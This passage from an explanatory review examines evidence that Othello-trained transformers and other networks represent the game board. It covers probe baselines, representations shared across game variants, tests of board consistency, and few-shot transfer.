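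Judging by the printed algorithm, one explanation is that the unsupervised score may be calculated only from the pairs chosen during refinement, which the method selects because they are close together. *MUSE*, the software that Yuan and Søgaard used, has a similar score for choosing between maps when no translations are known. It builds its own dictionary and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs in it. Conneau and colleagues used that average to decide when to stop training, but they judged the final maps by whether the translations were right. If the Othello figures are averages of this kind, a high score shows that the method found close matches, but not that the matched hidden states came from the same position.

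The printed formula also doesn't show how the method handles models of different widths. A rotation can only align vectors of the same length, but GPT-2's hidden states have 768 to 1,600 numbers, depending on the version, while those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 have 4,096. The earlier study of images and text used PCA to shorten the longer vectors. If Yuan and Søgaard did the same, the similarity describes only the part of the larger model's hidden states that PCA kept, and PCA might have discarded information about individual squares.

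### Neighbouring squares

Yuan and Søgaard also checked whether the models represent the geometry of the board, which they had said probes could not measure. They compared the embedding of a model's most probable next move (the vector that represents that square in the model's vocabulary) with the embeddings of the other squares. The most similar embedding belonged to an adjacent square.

A single match of this kind is weak evidence. A square has at most eight neighbours among the 59 other playable squares, so a random choice would pick a neighbour up to 14% of the time. A full test would count how many of the 60 squares have a neighbour's embedding as their nearest, and compare that count with an untrained model's.

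Even a consistent pattern would have a simpler explanation than a map of the board. Every new disc must touch an opposing disc, so play spreads outward from the centre and nearby squares often become available at similar times. Word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and the same process could give neighbouring squares similar embeddings. The model would then have learned something true about the layout, but only from surface statistics, and the Othello World Model Hypothesis is that models learn more than these. A consistent difference between the embeddings of squares separated by the same step, such as one square to the right, would be stronger evidence of geometry.

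## Do stricter tests find a board inside these models?

Stricter tests find a board inside transformers trained on SYNTHETIC, but the evidence comes from Othello-GPT and similar small networks, not from Yuan and Søgaard's seven models. Othello-GPT trained on CHAMPIONSHIP fails tests that the SYNTHETIC version passes. Other experiments suggest that networks that make almost no illegal moves may still rely on something other than the board when they learn a new task.

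The claim that a network "has a board" can mean three things. The board is readable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The network uses the board if changing it there changes the predicted moves. The board guides new learning if the network, given a few examples of a new task, generalizes from them to other positions according to the board.

### How much can be guessed without computing flips?

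Li and colleagues compared their probes with probes on an untrained network, which is a fairly weak baseline. Garg used a stronger one, a classifier that predicts the state of each square from simple facts about the move list, without computing any flips. The fullest version uses the move number, whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

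Garg tested the released SYNTHETIC network on eight positions from each of 1,000 random games. The table gives the share of squares that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: move number and square | 62% | 62% |
| Baseline: also the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Baseline: also who placed each disc, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 74.5% | 98.6% |
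| Nonlinear probe on hidden states | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The fullest baseline scores about 80% largely because the move list shows exactly which squares are empty. It is right about 65% of the time on occupied squares.

The linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. A linear version of the baseline still reaches 76%, so the comparison does not depend on giving the baseline a more powerful classifier. Garg also trained linear probes on the baseline's information and the hidden states together. Adding the hidden states left accuracy for black and white at about 77%, but raised accuracy with relative coding from 81% to 99%.

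Garg divides a probe's gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, the same correction that Gröger and colleagues apply to similarity scores. By this measure, the linear probe with relative coding recovers 92% of what the baseline misses. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 45%, but this probably understates what the network represents. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions, and a probe with the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would recover roughly nine-tenths of the same gap.

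A baseline that guessed which discs had probably flipped would score higher, so less of the probe's accuracy could be attributed to the network. But only a very good baseline would change the conclusion. Even against a baseline of 90%, a probe accuracy of 98.6% would close 86% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Garg's experiment covers only one network and random games, and it does not test whether the network uses the board information that the probes decode. Nanda and colleagues' interventions on the same network had already shown that it does.

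### Two games in one network

Chawla and colleagues asked how a transformer organises its internal representations of the board when it learns two games at once. They trained networks of nearly the same design as Othello-GPT on 40 million random games, half from ordinary Othello and half from a variant. One variant keeps the rules but scrambles the names of the squares. In another, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked row. A third starts from a different position, has looser rules for legal moves, and removes outflanked discs.

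For the scrambled variant, the researchers trained linear probes on each game and compared the 192 directions for mine, yours and empty on all 64 squares. The average cosine similarity between matching directions was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After fitting one rotation per layer to align the directions, it was 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions, presumably because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to fit only 192 vectors.

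A second experiment tested whether the network can compute with rotated hidden states. The researchers fitted a single rotation on matching games in the two naming schemes. They then gave the network other games in the ordinary names, rotated its hidden states at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the right moves in the scrambled names. The score was close to 1 when they rotated the states at any one of the first seven layers and −2.9 without rotation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the later layers had to turn the rotated states into correct moves.

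For the variants with different rules, the researchers edited the network's representation of the board in one game using probe directions learned from the other. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits with the game's own probes, which suggests that the two games share a board format that the network uses.

However, the network does not represent every board that the moves could imply. Some move lists are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant that removes discs, but long lists of this kind almost never occur in random games of the variant. On these lists, probes at layer 5 recovered about 99% of the ordinary board but only about 67% of the variant's board. The network therefore represents the variant's board poorly where that board would rarely have helped it predict a move during training.

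All these comparisons are between two games inside one network. The same parameters process both games, so a shared format may save capacity. Separately trained networks don't have that reason to agree, so the result does not show that Yuan and Søgaard's seven models share a board representation. The figure of 0.68 also can't serve as the baseline missing from Yuan and Søgaard's comparison, because they aligned hidden states rather than probe directions. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

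Chawla and colleagues cite Yuan and Søgaard as evidence that the earlier Othello finding "replicates across architectures and training setups". This is fair for legal moves, if "architectures" means different kinds of transformer. But it overstates the evidence about the board, because Yuan and Søgaard did not train probes to read the board or change hidden states to see whether the moves changed. Chawla and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence of replication, since linear probes recovered the board in newly trained networks and interventions changed the networks' moves.

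### Two openings, one board

The moves C4, C3, D3 and the moves D3, C3, C4 produce the same Othello board with White to move, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used this fact to test world models using only the models' predictions, which avoids the objections to probes.

The test used boards that at least two of 1,000 simulated random games had reached through different sequences of moves. For each pair of openings that led to the same board, the network generated 30 continuations after one opening. The pair passed only if the network also gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other opening.

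A network could pass this test by ignoring the board and always accepting the same moves, so the researchers also compared openings that reach different boards. Some continuations are legal after one board but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts only after the board where they are legal. Precision is how often a continuation that the network accepts after only one board is legal after only that board.

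| Network | Same board, same continuations | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on CHAMPIONSHIP | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on SYNTHETIC | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both trained networks played only legal games when left alone. When the researchers replaced about a tenth of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the SYNTHETIC network's games were still legal, compared with 5% of the CHAMPIONSHIP network's. When they instead used the legal move the network gave the lowest probability, the figures were 99% and 1%.

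The score of 0.00 for the CHAMPIONSHIP network probably exaggerates its failure to track the board. People avoid many legal moves, so a network that predicts human play should give those moves a low probability. Two openings that reach the same board may also come from players with different habits, so different predictions could be correct. The test boards also came from random games, which are unlike the games this network learned from.

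The illegal moves the network made after the replacements still count as errors. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had recovered about 90% of the squares from this same network, so being able to read most of the board from a network evidently does not guarantee that it will play legally in unfamiliar positions.

The comparison does not show why the CHAMPIONSHIP network fails. It learned from far fewer games than the SYNTHETIC network, and human games also cover a narrower range of positions. Training a network on 130,000 random games would help separate these two explanations. The answer matters for Yuan and Søgaard's alignment results because each model they aligned had learned from only 20,000 games.

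### Learning a new task

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues argued that if a network has learned the board, it should use the board to generalise when it learns something new from a few examples. Similarly, a physicist who understands gravity can apply it to problems other than predicting orbits.

They tested the five networks whose top predictions were legal more than 99% of the time after training on Othello: the simple recurrent network (RNN), the LSTM, the transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. One passage of the paper gives this figure as about 90%, but that appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the results table.

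The researchers created 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. For each task, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, so openings that reached the same board had the same label. They then trained a fresh copy of the network on each task and recorded its answers for other openings. A network that generalised by the board would always give the same answer to openings that reached the same board, but would not give consistently similar answers to openings that reached different boards.

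The first score in the table measures how often two openings that reach the same board get the same answer. The second measures how often openings that reach different boards get different answers. Two different boards can receive the same label by chance, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. One sentence in an appendix reverses the ends of this scale, but the appendix also says that larger values are better, which agrees with the table. "Untrained" means a network that started with random parameters and learned only the small tasks.

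| Network | Same board, trained on Othello | Same board, untrained | Different boards, trained on Othello | Different boards, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Learning Othello made four of the five networks more consistent about openings that reach the same board, but it also made all five more likely to give the same answer for different boards. The transformer's consistency score did not improve, and its score for telling different boards apart fell by 0.22, so on this test it used the board less well than an untrained transformer.

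The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. To check, they split the pairs of different boards by whether both allowed the same moves. The different-board score was 0.46 to 0.55 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.61 to 0.80 for the rest, and the gap was statistically significant for every network. They also retrained networks to output the board itself. Many of the resulting boards had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

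The grouping is only a tendency, since a network that tracked nothing but legal moves would score about 0 on pairs that share them. It may also have another cause. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other boards do, and a network that tracked every disc might also give similar answers to similar boards. Comparing pairs that differ by the same number of discs would help separate these explanations.

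The test also does not cover the middle or end of the game, because all its positions come from 210 ten-move openings that lead to one board. The scores depend heavily on the number of examples. With 500 examples per task instead of 100, the transformer's different-board score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its same-board score fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

### Why a readable board may not guide learning

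An Othello network is trained to predict the next move, and representing the board is only a means to that end. Work on individual neurons shows part of how the network gets from the board to a move. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that short rules about the board describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. Many of these neurons respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off the neurons for one such pattern lowered the probability of the matching move about twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did. The effect was only partial, so the network must have other ways of finding legal moves.

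*From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves in the hidden states after layer 5, so information about legality is available alongside the board. The last layers must turn this information into predictions, and a new task normally starts from their output. With only 100 examples, adjusting what the network already computes about legal moves may be easier than recovering the board from earlier layers. This would explain the grouping that Vafa and colleagues found, and it is consistent with evidence that changing the board in the middle layers changes the predicted moves. It remains an inference, because the researchers did not intervene on the board while the networks learned the new tasks.

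The random labels may matter too. Othello-GPT represents the board as 64 separate squares, which makes some questions easy to answer, such as how many discs each player has. A random label for a whole board has no simple relation to any square, so a network could represent all 64 squares correctly and still have difficulty learning the label.

Vafa and colleagues' other results support this explanation. They also trained the networks to predict three natural properties of the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. Networks that had first learned Othello did better than untrained ones in every case. The transformer had gained nothing from Othello on either random-label score, but it gained more than any other network on the first two of these tasks. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on the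 first and from 86% to 97% on the second.

The paper reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on these tasks and a ratio of the two random-label scores, and concludes that networks with better scores transfer better. However, it omits the signs of the correlations and compares only five kinds of network. The RNN had the highest different-board score of the networks trained on Othello but the lowest accuracy on all three natural tasks. Training on Othello can evidently help a network answer new questions about the board, even when the network does not treat each board as a separate category.
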